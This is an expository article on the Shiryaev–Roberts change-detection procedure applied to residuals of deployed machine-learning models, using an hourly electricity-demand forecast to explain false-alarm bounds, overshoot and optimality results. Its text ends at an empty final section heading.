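# Shiryaev–Roberts change detection on the prediction residuals of deployed AI models

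## Deployed models, residuals and the problem of detecting a change quickly

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, from a stream of measurements, that the process producing them has changed. After each measurement, a procedure either waits for the next or raises an alarm. It can err by raising the alarm before anything has changed or long afterwards. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and its uses now range from machine maintenance to detecting the start of an epidemic. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, one of the standard methods, adds up the evidence for a change at every possible past moment and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A newer use of such methods is monitoring deployed machine-learning models, whose predictions can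 get worse as conditions change after training.

### A forecast every hour

Suppose an electricity supplier uses a model to forecast a city's demand for the coming hour from the temperature, the time of day and the day of the week. The true figure is available from the meters soon after the hour ends. The residual is the observed outcome minus the prediction, so if the model forecasts 900 megawatts and the city draws 930, the residual is 30 megawatts. The word also covers other measures of prediction error, such as the squared error or, for a classifier, 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. Suppose that in normal operation the supplier's residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. Dividing each by 20 makes them standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the residual of 30 megawatts becomes 1.5.

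The supplier fitted the model to past hours. The training distribution is the joint probability distribution from which the inputs and outcomes of those hours were drawn. Classical machine-learning theory assumes that later cases come from the same distribution, but Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) say in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that this cannot hold in practice. They classify departures from the training distribution by what changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. For example, a hot summer brings temperatures that were rare in the training data, but a given temperature at a given hour still produces the same demand. Their medical example is a model that was trained on elderly patients and is now used for younger ones. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. If a factory opens and draws 20 megawatts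 round the clock, the same weather at the same hour now goes with higher demand. In a hospital, a new clinical guideline can change the diagnosis for a patient with the same measurements.

The factory raises the average residual from 0 to 1 standard deviation without changing the spread. The distribution of the monitored stream before such a change is called the pre-change law, and the distribution afterwards is called the post-change law. In this example, both are normal.

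One reason to monitor residuals rather than inputs, such as the supplier's temperature readings, is that a residual is a single number however many inputs the model has. The supplier's model has only three, but a model that reads chest X-rays takes in an image of many thousands of pixels, and distributions of images are hard to compare. Residuals also bear directly on the model's performance, which is what the operator cares about. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that error-based methods capture a drop in performance directly, whereas a shift in the data may not affect performance. However, error-based methods need the true outcomes, which for many models come late or never.

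The choice of score still affects which changes a monitor can detect. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models went on ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the rates at which patients actually fell ill. The difference between outcome and predicted probability would have shifted, but a monitor that tracked only the ranking would have raised no alarm during the nine years.

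### How operators watch their models now

Most monitoring in use is simpler than the methods in the theory of change detection. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on models in live use. Among the most common techniques for detecting trouble were checking a metric against a fixed threshold and measuring the distance between current and reference data. Operators who had true outcomes mostly used them in threshold checks. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept shift as such. There is little evidence that these techniques work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live production.

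Guan and colleagues describe the usual rule for a model whose outcomes are known. The operator computes a performance metric over a recent window and declares degradation when the metric falls more than a chosen margin below its value on the validation data. Other tools run a statistical test. According to its documentation, the monitoring tool Evidently AI defaults to a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numerical data when the reference set has at most 1,000 observations. The test compares the current values with the reference values, and the tool reports drift when the p-value is 0.05 or less. For larger reference sets, the default is a distance with a cut-off of 0.1.

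Monitoring in medicine is often looser still. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing approaches as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a finding that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring in 2025. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists setting baselines and thresholds among the gaps, and detecting drift among the barriers.

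A margin or a p-value determines whether the monitor raises an alarm at a single check. It doesn't determine how often the monitor will raise false alarms over a year of checks, which is what the person who answers them needs to know.

### Why a test repeated every hour must fail

Suppose the supplier tests each hour's data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of n hours without a false alarm is 0.95ⁿ, which is 29% for a day and about 2 in 10,000 for a week. On average, the first false alarm comes after 20 hours.

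Real monitors often test overlapping stretches of data, so successive results are similar and false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would with independent tests. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, measured this effect in simulations. After a 30-day run-in, each day their test searched the preceding week for a change, with a fixed threshold of 0.05. In a single stream with no change, at least one false alarm occurred in 18% of 7-day periods and 31% of 14-day periods. Independent tests at 5% would have given 30% and 51%. A false alarm is still certain eventually if the observations are independent and each test covers a window of fixed length, because one can pick out tests far enough apart to share no data. Those tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

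Making each test stricter delays false alarms but also makes real changes harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, so the number of tests must be known in advance. Martin and colleagues applied it week by week, aiming for a 20% chance of a false alarm per week. The correction was stricter than necessary, with a false alarm rate of only 9%, and after a shift of one standard deviation the test raised an alarm within the week in only 40% of runs. When they calibrated the threshold by simulation instead, the test met the 20% target and detected the shift in 66% of runs.

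### Monitoring as a stopping problem

The difficulty comes from treating each hour as a separate experiment. The supplier needs a single rule for when to raise the alarm, judged over the whole life of the monitor. Statisticians call such a rule a stopping time, T. It is the hour at which the alarm goes off, and whether T equals n may depend only on the first n residuals. "Raise the alarm one hour before the worst miss of the month" is not a stopping time, because nobody can follow it without knowing the future.

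Let ν be the hour of the first residual that follows the post-change distribution. An alarm at hour T is false if T < ν; otherwise, the detection delay is T − ν. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that keep adapting after release, likewise requires a monitor to raise no alarm while performance holds and to raise one as soon as possible after performance falls by more than the operator will tolerate.

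Nobody knows when or whether a change will come, so the measure of false alarms should not depend on the change time ν. The usual choice is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations until a false alarm when no change ever happens. The hourly test at 5% has an ARL of 20. A supplier who can tolerate roughly one false alarm a month wants an ARL of about 720. Because the ARL is only an average, an ARL of a month does not guarantee a month without false alarms. The hourly test, for example, has a 64% chance of a false alarm within its first 20 hours.

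The delay depends on when the change comes, since the monitor may be closer to raising an alarm at some times than at others. A common criterion, due to the statistician Moshe Pollak, averages the delay for each change time ν over the runs with no earlier alarm. The largest of these averages is the worst-case average delay. The task is then to find a stopping time that minimises this delay among all those whose average run length is at least some chosen γ.

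How small it can get depends on how much each residual reveals. The likelihood ratio, Λ, measures this for a single observation: it is the probability density of the observation under the post-change law divided by its density under the pre-change law. For the supplier, with normal curves centred on 1 and 0, the ratio at a residual x works out as

Λ = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2).

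A residual of 2 is about 4.5 times as probable after the factory opens as before. A residual of 0 is 0.61 times as probable, which is mild evidence against a change, and a residual of 0.5 is equally probable before and after, so it is not evidence either way.

Taking natural logarithms turns products of ratios into sums, and here log Λ = x − 1/2. The information number, I, is the average of log Λ per observation after the change, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After the factory opens x averages 1, so

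I = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Before the change, x averages 0 and log Λ averages −0.5. Evidence for a change therefore falls by an average of half a unit an hour in normal operation and rises at the same rate after the change. For a shift of μ standard deviations, the same calculation gives I = μ²/2, so halving the shift cuts the information to a quarter.

The information number I limits how quickly a change can be detected. Halme and Koivunen give the classical lower bound on delay. As γ grows, no procedure with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case average delay smaller than about (log γ)/I. With γ = 720 and I = 0.5, this comes to 13 hours. The bound holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and at an average run length of a month the terms it neglects amount to some hours, so 13 hours is a rough estimate, not a strict minimum. The bound is more useful for showing how slowly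 delay grows with γ. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from one false alarm a month to one a year adds only about five hours of delay. In simulations with a shift of half a standard deviation, Halme and Koivunen found that the delays of two standard procedures, including Shiryaev–Roberts, grew with log γ at the rate the bound predicts.

An alternative is a plain threshold on each hour's residual, as in the control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced for manufacturing. To give one false alarm a month, the threshold must be about 3 standard deviations. After the factory opens, a residual has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it each hour, so the alarm takes about 43 hours on average. For one false alarm a year, the threshold rises to about 3.7 standard deviations and the average wait to more than eleven days. The chart ignores all earlier residuals, which hold most of the evidence for a small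 change. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot an extreme case, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, for which I is only 0.005. The change is not visible in the plotted data, but a procedure that accumulated the evidence detected it after about 500 observations.

An alternative to accepting recurring false alarms is to limit the chance of ever raising one. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a sequential test by this condition, keeping the chance below a fixed level, such as 5%, however long the data run. This suits a task with a natural end, but for a forecast that runs for years it can greatly delay detection. If the test has a 95% chance of never giving a false alarm, its average run length is infinite, and by the bound above its worst-case average delay is infinite too. The delay can be arbitrarily long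 if the change comes late enough. The classical theory therefore allows false alarms and controls how often they occur.

These calculations assumed what Veeravalli and Banerjee call the i.i.d. model, in which observations are independent and follow one known, fixed distribution before the change and another after it. The supplier's residuals mostly violate these assumptions. A cold front that makes the forecast too low at six o'clock will probably make it too low at seven. The supplier can only estimate the pre-change distribution from a few weeks of past residuals. Forecast errors may be larger in winter than in spring even when nothing has broken, and nobody knows in advance whether the next change will be a factory drawing 20 megawatts or take a quite different form.

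So the likelihood ratio that the monitor computes will be wrong to some degree. The guarantee on false alarms can still hold, because it requires only a single condition on a conditional mean, which a wrong likelihood ratio can satisfy. But the guarantee of the shortest possible delay requires the true likelihood ratio.

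## How the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence over every possible change time because the supplier does not know at which hour to start accumulating it. Albert Shiryaev introduced the procedure in 1961 and 1963 for Brownian motion, a random path in continuous time whose drift changes at an unknown moment. S. W. Roberts independently arrived at the version for separate observations in 1966, in a comparison of control charts. For a long time, the procedure interested mostly theorists. *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) still described its applications in quality control as "essentially nonexistent".

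### A sum over possible change times

Suppose n residuals have arrived, and consider the possibility that the change came at hour k. If it did, residuals 1 to k − 1 follow the pre-change law and residuals k to n follow the post-change law. If no change has come, all n follow the pre-change law. When the residuals are independent, the probability density of the whole record is a product with one factor per hour, and dividing the first density by the second cancels the factors before hour k. The likelihood ratio for a change at hour k is therefore Λ_k × Λ_{k+1} × … × Λ_n. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the sum of these ratios over every k:

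R_n = Σ_{k=1}^{n} Λ_k Λ_{k+1} ⋯ Λ_n.

The procedure raises an alarm at the first hour when R_n reaches the threshold A. Nobody has to store the past residuals to compute it. Every term in the sum contains the factor Λ_n. Taking that factor out leaves 1, from the term for a change at hour n itself, plus the previous sum R_{n−1}. Hence

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) Λ_n, with R_0 = 0.

If the supplier's standardized residuals x are standard normal and the design shift is 1 standard deviation, the likelihood ratio is Λ = exp(x − 0.5). Suppose the residuals over five hours are 4, −10, 28, 22 and 36 megawatts, or 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8 standard deviations.

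| Hour n | Residual x | Λ_n | 1 + R_{n−1} | R_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.46 | 1.64 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 5.03 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 10.17 | 37 |

None of these residuals would have triggered an alarm on a Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 standard deviations. The final value of 37 is the sum of five likelihood ratios: 4.5 for a change at hour 1, 6.0 for hour 2, 16.4 for hour 3, 6.7 for hour 4 and 3.7 for hour 5. Hour 3 is the most likely start of the change, but the other four hours contribute more than half of the total.

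The best-known alternative, the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), keeps only the largest of these ratios. E. S. Page published it in 1954. Its statistic is V_n = max{1, V_{n−1}} Λ_n, which differs from the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion only in using max{1, V} instead of 1 + R. On the same five residuals, V is 0.74, 0.37, 2.5, 4.5 and 16.4. Most textbooks write CUSUM in logarithms, as W_n = max{0, W_{n−1} + log Λ_n}, a running total that resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe CUSUM as a maximum likelihood method, because it relies on the single best-supported change time, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure as quasi-Bayesian.

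### Where the sum comes from

The Bayesian connection explains why an unweighted sum makes sense. Suppose that each hour, if no change has happened yet, one happens with probability ρ, so the probability that it happens at hour k is ρ(1 − ρ)^{k−1}. Suppose also that a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and each hour of delay after a real change adds a loss of c. Shiryaev proved that raising the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened, given the residuals so far, reaches a certain level minimizes the expected loss.

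Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show how this probability turns into the sum. By Bayes' formula, a change at hour k has weight ρ(1 − ρ)^{k−1} Λ_k ⋯ Λ_n, while "no change yet" has weight (1 − ρ)^n. Adding the first weight over all k up to n and dividing by the second gives the odds that the change has happened:

odds = ρ R_{ρ,n},

where R_{ρ,n} is the same sum as R_n except that Λ/(1 − ρ) replaces each Λ. As ρ goes to zero, the division by 1 − ρ ceases to matter and R_{ρ,n} becomes R_n. Every hour is then as likely a change time as any other, which is why the terms carry equal weight.

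The odds go to zero along with ρ, so a fixed probability threshold would never trigger an alarm in the limit. The limiting rule instead uses a fixed threshold on R. Pollak proved in 1985 that Shiryaev's rules converge to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure if the cost c approaches a suitable value as ρ shrinks, and the procedure's main optimality results depend on this limit. When ρ is small but positive, the odds that a change has occurred are about ρR. After the five residuals above, a supplier who expects a change about once in 1,000 hours would put the odds at about 37/1,000, a probability just under 4%.

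### Starting above zero

The recursion can also begin at a positive number r, called the head start. This adds r × Λ_1 ⋯ Λ_n to the statistic, so a change already in force at hour 1 gets weight 1 + r and any later change still gets weight 1. *On Optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Detecting a Change in Distribution* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2010) shows that the head start corresponds, in the Bayesian problem, to a probability of rρ that the change came before monitoring began. With r = 4.66, the five residuals above take R to 58 instead of 37.

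A head start helps the monitor detect early changes faster. It also brings false alarms sooner unless the operator raises the threshold, which slows detection of late changes. Polunchenko searched for the combination of head start and threshold with the smallest worst-case average delay. For a shift of 1 standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000, the best head start is 4.66 with a threshold of 562.54. In the worst case, the monitor then needs an average of 9.65 post-change residuals to raise the alarm, counting the one that triggers it. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports an average of 11.14 without a head start. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the best head start is about 210 and reduces this average from 298.5 to 202.8. Polunchenko advises against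 a head start when the operator expects the process to stay normal for a long time.

### Why the average run length is at least A

Suppose no change ever comes. The average of Λ_n then weights each value of the ratio by the pre-change density. That density cancels the denominator of the ratio and leaves the post-change density, whose total is 1. So Λ_n averages exactly 1, whatever the earlier residuals were, and

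E[R_n | past] = (1 + R_{n−1}) × 1 = R_{n−1} + 1.

In normal operation, R rises by 1 an hour on average, so R_n − n is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value.

Now let T be the hour of the first alarm, pick any fixed hour m, and look at the process at T or at m, whichever comes first. A martingale that stops at such a time, with an upper limit fixed in advance, keeps its starting average. Since R_n − n starts at zero, the expected value of R when the process stops equals the expected number of hours until then. In runs where the alarm has come by hour m, R is at least A when the process stops, and in the others it is at least zero. It follows that

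A × P(T ≤ m) ≤ E[min(T, m)].

If a false alarm is certain to come eventually, then as m grows without limit, the left side tends to A and the right side tends to E[T], the average run length, so the average run length is at least A. If there is a chance that no false alarm ever comes, the average run length is infinite and the bound still holds. Du, Sokolov and Polunchenko (2014), in *An Exact Formula for the Average Run Length to False Alarm*, give the argument for a monitor with a head start r, for which the bound is A − r.

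An operator who wants false alarms at least 720 hours apart on average can therefore set A to 720. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the bound is exact in one extreme case. If Λ equals 1 at every step, R_n equals n, and the alarm comes when n reaches A. In the same case, the CUSUM statistic V would stay at 1 forever. CUSUM's average run length is also at least its threshold, because V never exceeds R, but it can be much longer.

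Since min(T, m) cannot exceed m, the inequality also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m hours to m/A. With A = 720, that is at most 3.3% for the first day. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a long average run length does not ensure such a limit by itself. In his example, a rule raises its alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is 4, but its chance of an alarm at the first observation is 50%, above the 25% that a bound of m/4 would allow.

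For high thresholds, the waiting time until the first false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, as Pollak and Tartakovsky prove in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. They also simulated 100,000 runs on exponentially distributed data with a threshold of 100. The waiting time averaged 399.5 observations with a standard deviation of 396.9, which is close to an exponential distribution, where the mean and standard deviation are equal. If the average run length is 1,000 hours, about half of all first false alarms therefore come within 693 hours.

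### Overshoot

In that simulation, the average run length was four times the threshold A because of overshoot, which happens when R jumps past the threshold. By the martingale argument, the average run length equals the average value of R at the alarm, which can be well above A. In the supplier's case, for example, one residual of 2 multiplies 1 + R by 4.5.

For large thresholds, a good approximation is

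average run length ≈ A/ξ − r,

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the two laws. To define it, take the running total of log Λ after a change and record by how much it exceeds a high level when it first crosses. ξ is the average of exp(−excess). For a shift of μ in the mean of a normal distribution, Polunchenko gives the formula

ξ = (2/μ²) exp{−2 Σ_{m=1}^{∞} Φ(−μ√m/2)/m},

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At μ = 1 it comes to about 0.56, so a threshold of 559 gives an average run length near 1,000. Moustakides and colleagues, who solved the exact equations numerically, found an average run length of 1,000.79 for a threshold of 560.37. CUSUM needs a threshold of only 159.35 for nearly the same average run length, so the two statistics cannot share a threshold. Smaller shifts produce smaller jumps, and at μ = 0.1 the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold for an average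 run length of 1,000 rises to 943.

Ignoring overshoot makes false alarms rarer than intended. If the supplier sets A to 1,000, false alarms come about 1,785 hours apart, and real changes take a little over an hour longer to detect. Correcting for overshoot removes this extra delay, but the correction relies on the normal model, which the bound does not need.

### What the proof requires

The proof used only one fact about Λ_n, that it averages 1 given the past. Even that is more than it needs. If the conditional average is at most 1, R rises by at most 1 an hour on average whenever it starts from zero, and more generally the expected value of R at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. The inequality above still follows. Shin and colleagues build a general theory on this condition, which reads

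E[Λ_n | past] ≤ 1 in normal operation.

Λ_n can then be any non-negative number computed from the data up to hour n. It does not have to be a likelihood ratio. The residuals may depend on each other, and their distribution may vary from hour to hour. For example, if a residual x can never fall below −5 and its mean given the past is at most zero, then 1 + x/5 satisfies the condition, and the average run length is at least A whatever the rest of the distribution is. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form over CUSUM when nobody can calibrate a threshold. With the same threshold A, the bound holds for both, and the Shiryaev–Roberts alarm never comes later than the CUSUM alarm.

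The supplier's own score, exp(x − 0.5), leaves less room for error. If a residual is normal with mean b and standard deviation s given the past, the score averages exp(b + (s² − 1)/2). The proof requires this average to be at most 1. When b = 0, that holds as long as s is at most 1, so overestimating the spread doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If s is 1.2, however, the average is about 1.25 and the proof no longer applies.

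The condition on the average score must also hold given the past, not only across all hours. Suppose each residual is standard normal overall but has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The score still averages 1 over all hours. But after a residual of 2, the next residual has mean 1 and variance 0.75, and its score averages 2.4. High scores therefore tend to follow high scores, which makes the products in R grow faster than the proof allows.

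### The false-alarm exponent

When the condition fails, false alarms become more frequent, but by how much depends on the error. A useful measure is the false-alarm exponent, θ, the power of the threshold at which the average run length grows. For independent residuals with a negative average of log Λ, Pollak and Tartakovsky's paper on exit times shows, using a 1973 theorem of Harry Kesten, that the average run length is of order A^θ, where θ is the positive number for which

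E[Λ^θ] = 1 in normal operation.

The exponent θ comes from a bound on martingales. Each value of Λ^θ averages 1, so the product of these values from any starting hour onward is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1. The chance that such a martingale ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. With L = A^θ, this means the chance that the likelihood ratio from a given starting hour ever reaches A is at most A^{−θ}. If each hour is a fresh start with roughly that chance of reaching A, the wait is of order A^θ hours. The same exponent applies to CUSUM.

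If log Λ is normal with mean a and variance v, then E[Λ^θ] = exp(θa + θ²v/2), which equals 1 when θ = −2a/v. In words,

θ = −2 × (mean of log Λ) / (long-run variance of log Λ),

with both quantities taken before the change. The long-run variance is the variance of the sum of log Λ over a long stretch, divided by the length of the stretch. For independent residuals it is the ordinary variance. It is larger when neighbouring residuals tend to miss in the same direction, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling. Applying the formula to dependent residuals is a heuristic, which treats the sum over a long stretch as normal and repeats the calculation.

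When the model is right, θ is 1. For a design shift of μ, log Λ = μx − μ²/2, which has mean −μ²/2 and variance μ² before the change, so θ = −2 × (−μ²/2)/μ² = 1. This also holds without normality, because any true likelihood ratio averages 1 before the change, so E[Λ^θ] = 1 at θ = 1. For independent residuals, θ is at least 1 exactly when Λ averages at most 1, so the same errors are harmless by the exponent as by the condition in the proof.

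Suppose the supplier's residuals have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. The mean of log Λ is still −0.5, but its variance is 1.44, so θ falls to 0.69. With a threshold of 559, A^θ is about 81, which gives only the order of magnitude of the average run length in hours, because the rule leaves out a constant factor. That factor is about 1.8 when the model is right and changes when the model is wrong. The rule is more informative about the effect of raising the threshold. With θ = 0.69, raising the threshold tenfold lengthens the average run length only about fivefold, and lengthening it tenfold takes a threshold nearly 28 times as high.

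An error in the mean does more damage when the monitor is designed to find smaller changes. If the residuals average b instead of zero in normal operation, the formula gives θ = 1 − 2b/μ. An offset of a tenth of a standard deviation lowers θ to 0.8 for a design shift of 1 and to 0.6 for a design shift of 0.5. Once the offset exceeds half the design shift, log Λ has a positive average even in normal operation. R then climbs steadily, and the average run length grows only in proportion to log A, so no practical threshold can keep false alarms rare.

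## What has been proved optimal, and under which assumptions

Among procedures with equally rare false alarms, the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts from zero, has the smallest average delay for a change that comes long after monitoring began. It is not minimax optimal, because CUSUM has a smaller worst-case delay. With a well-chosen head start, Shiryaev–Roberts comes very close to the smallest possible worst-case average delay, but it has been proved to reach that minimum only in special cases. All these results assume that the residuals are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

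### Three measures of delay

A delay criterion summarizes the delays for all possible change times and earlier residuals in a single number, which a procedure should minimize. As before, γ is the smallest permitted average run length.

Gary Lorden's criterion, from 1971, is the worst case over both the change time and the past. For each change time ν and each possible record of earlier residuals, one computes the expected delay

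E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | past],

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The largest of these values is Lorden's delay.

Pollak's criterion, the worst-case average delay, takes the worst case over the change time but averages over the past. In symbols, it is the largest value, over all ν, of

E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

Pollak's delay is never larger than Lorden's, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. In *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) call Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic and prefer Pollak's for practical purposes.

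The stationary delay, which involves no worst case, is the expected time from the change to the next alarm, in the limit as the change time ν goes to infinity. It assumes that the operator restarts the monitor from zero after every false alarm and that the change comes after many such restarts.

For example, suppose the factory opens just after a run of very low residuals has pushed R almost to zero. Lorden's criterion is the delay from that unfavourable value. Pollak's criterion averages the delay over all the values R might have reached by that hour, including others such as 5 or 50. The stationary delay also averages over the time since the last restart.

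Lorden's criterion gives the same value as Pollak's for both CUSUM and the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. As Moustakides and colleagues point out, the worst case for both procedures is a change already in force at the first hour. R starts at zero, its lowest possible value, and CUSUM treats any V below 1 as 1, so no earlier data can leave either procedure further from its alarm threshold than it was at the start.

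### The exact results

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided the threshold makes the average run length exactly γ. Lorden had proved this only in the limit of very rare false alarms. The two worst-case criteria agree for both procedures, so the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can never beat CUSUM by Pollak's criterion either.

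Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure exactly minimizes the summed delay,

Σ_{k=1}^{∞} E_k[(T − k)⁺].

This sum runs over every possible change time k, and a run with a false alarm before hour k contributes zero. The proof starts from Shiryaev's Bayesian problem, with its cost c per hour of delay. Subtract the expected loss from 1, divide by ρ, and let ρ go to zero. The result tends to

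E_∞[T] − c × (summed delay),

where E_∞ is the average when no change ever happens, so that E_∞[T] is the average run length. Shiryaev's rule minimizes the loss for each ρ, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, as the limit of these rules, maximizes this difference. Among procedures with the same average run length, it must therefore have the smallest summed delay.

A second formula makes the result more intuitive. If the change comes at hour k, the probability that the monitor has still raised no alarm after hour n is the average of Λ_k ⋯ Λ_n over no-change runs, counting only those without an alarm by then. Adding over k turns the product into R_n, and adding over n gives

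summed delay = E_∞[R_1 + R_2 + ⋯ + R_{T−1}].

*Minimax Optimality of Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Drift Change Detection* (Banerjee and Moustakides, 2016) uses the continuous-time version of this identity. Each hour of monitoring adds 1 to the run length and the current value of R to the summed delay. A threshold on R therefore reaches a given average run length with the least summed delay, because it keeps the monitor running while R is low and stops it when R is high.

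Renewal theory, the study of processes that keep restarting, links the summed delay to the stationary delay. Long after launch, the chance that the change falls in the k-th hour since the last restart is P_∞(T ≥ k)/E_∞[T]. Multiplying this by the average delay for a change at hour k and summing over k gives the summed delay divided by the average run length. So the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also minimizes the stationary delay for every γ.

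### How close one can get by Pollak's criterion

No general solution is known for Pollak's criterion. Polunchenko (2016), in *Asymptotic Near-Minimaxity of the Randomized Shiryaev-Roberts-Pollak Change-Point Detection Procedure*, describes finding one as a major open problem. Theorists therefore compare procedures with the unknown optimum as γ grows. A procedure is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the smallest possible delay tends to 1, second-order optimal if the difference between the two stays bounded, and third-order optimal if that difference tends to zero.

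First-order optimality requires only that the ratio of a procedure's delay to the smallest possible delay approach 1 as γ grows. Because the smallest possible delay grows with log γ, the difference between the two delays can keep growing too. For example, a procedure that took 110 hours where the optimum was 100, and 10,100 hours where it was 10,000, could still be first-order optimal.

CUSUM and the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure are both second-order optimal. The plain procedure loses time because it starts from zero. By the time a late change comes, R has usually reached some positive value, which shortens the delay, whereas a change at launch finds R at zero. For high thresholds, the survey by Polunchenko and Tartakovsky gives the average delay as approximately

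(log A + κ − C)/I,

where κ is the average overshoot of log Λ and C is a constant that is larger for a late change than for a change at launch. The difference between the two values of C, divided by I, is the time lost. It does not shrink as γ grows, and it can be large when the change is small.

In 1985, Pollak proposed starting R at a random value. In runs without an alarm, the distribution of R settles to a fixed form, called the quasi-stationary distribution. If the operator draws the starting value from this distribution, R keeps the same distribution as long as there is no change or alarm, so the average delay is the same for every change time. Pollak proved that this version is third-order optimal. For Brownian motion, Polunchenko showed that its distance from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(μ²γ), up to a constant factor.

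The version with a fixed head start r is also third-order optimal when r is chosen so that a change at launch and a late change have the same average detection delay. As γ grows, the best r approaches a constant.

For more than two decades it seemed possible that Pollak's randomized version was exactly optimal, since a constant delay is what one would expect of a minimax solution. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky disproved this in 2010. Their argument begins with a lower bound on the worst-case average delay of any procedure. Let D_k be a procedure's average delay for a change at hour k, given no earlier alarm. The largest D_k is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and in particular

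max D_k ≥ (r D_1 + Σ_k P_∞(T ≥ k) D_k) / (r + E_∞[T]).

Here each change time is weighted by the probability that a no-change run lasts that long, and a change at launch gets an extra weight r. By the same Bayesian argument as before, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with head start r minimizes the right-hand side among all procedures with average run length at least γ, so the minimum is a lower bound on the largest D_k of every such procedure. If all of the head-started procedure's D_k are equal, their average equals their maximum, and the procedure is exactly optimal.

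The bound is useful even where nobody can make the D_k exactly equal. With r = 0, it is the stationary delay of the plain procedure. For a shift of 1 standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000, Moustakides and colleagues computed this delay as 9.64 residuals, counting the one that triggers the alarm, as do all the delay figures that follow. The best head-started version has a worst-case average delay of 9.65, so an exactly optimal procedure, if somebody finds one, could shorten the delay by at most about a hundredth of a residual. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the bound is 193.5 and the best head-started version's delay is 202.8, so an optimal procedure could shorten it by at most about 5%.

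The counterexample uses exponentially distributed data, such as waiting times between equipment failures, whose mean falls from 1 to 1/2. The likelihood ratio is Λ = 2e^{−x}, and before the change e^{−x} is uniform between 0 and 1. Given R_{n−1}, the next value R_n is then uniform between 0 and 2(1 + R_{n−1}), which is at least 2. If the threshold A is below 2 and no alarm has come, R_n is uniform between 0 and A whatever R_{n−1} was. The starting value therefore stops mattering after one observation, and the average delay is the same for a change at any hour from the second on. The head start r = √(1 + A) − 1 gives a change at the first hour the same average delay, so this fixed start is exactly optimal.

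Pollak's random start gives the same delay as the fixed start at the same threshold, but its average run length is shorter. When the thresholds are set so that both have an average run length of 2, the worst-case average delay is 1.316 observations for the fixed start and 1.333 for the random one. The proof works only for average run lengths below about 2.22, which are too short for practical monitoring. It shows that Pollak's version is not optimal in general, but it does not establish that the fixed start is optimal at useful run lengths.

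Banerjee and Moustakides's optimality result is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It covers the head-started Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for detecting a drift in Brownian motion. The result uses a modified criterion in which the change time follows an exponential distribution of unknown rate, with some unknown probability that the change was present from the start. The final inequality in the proof is a conjecture, which they checked numerically.

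### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts in numbers

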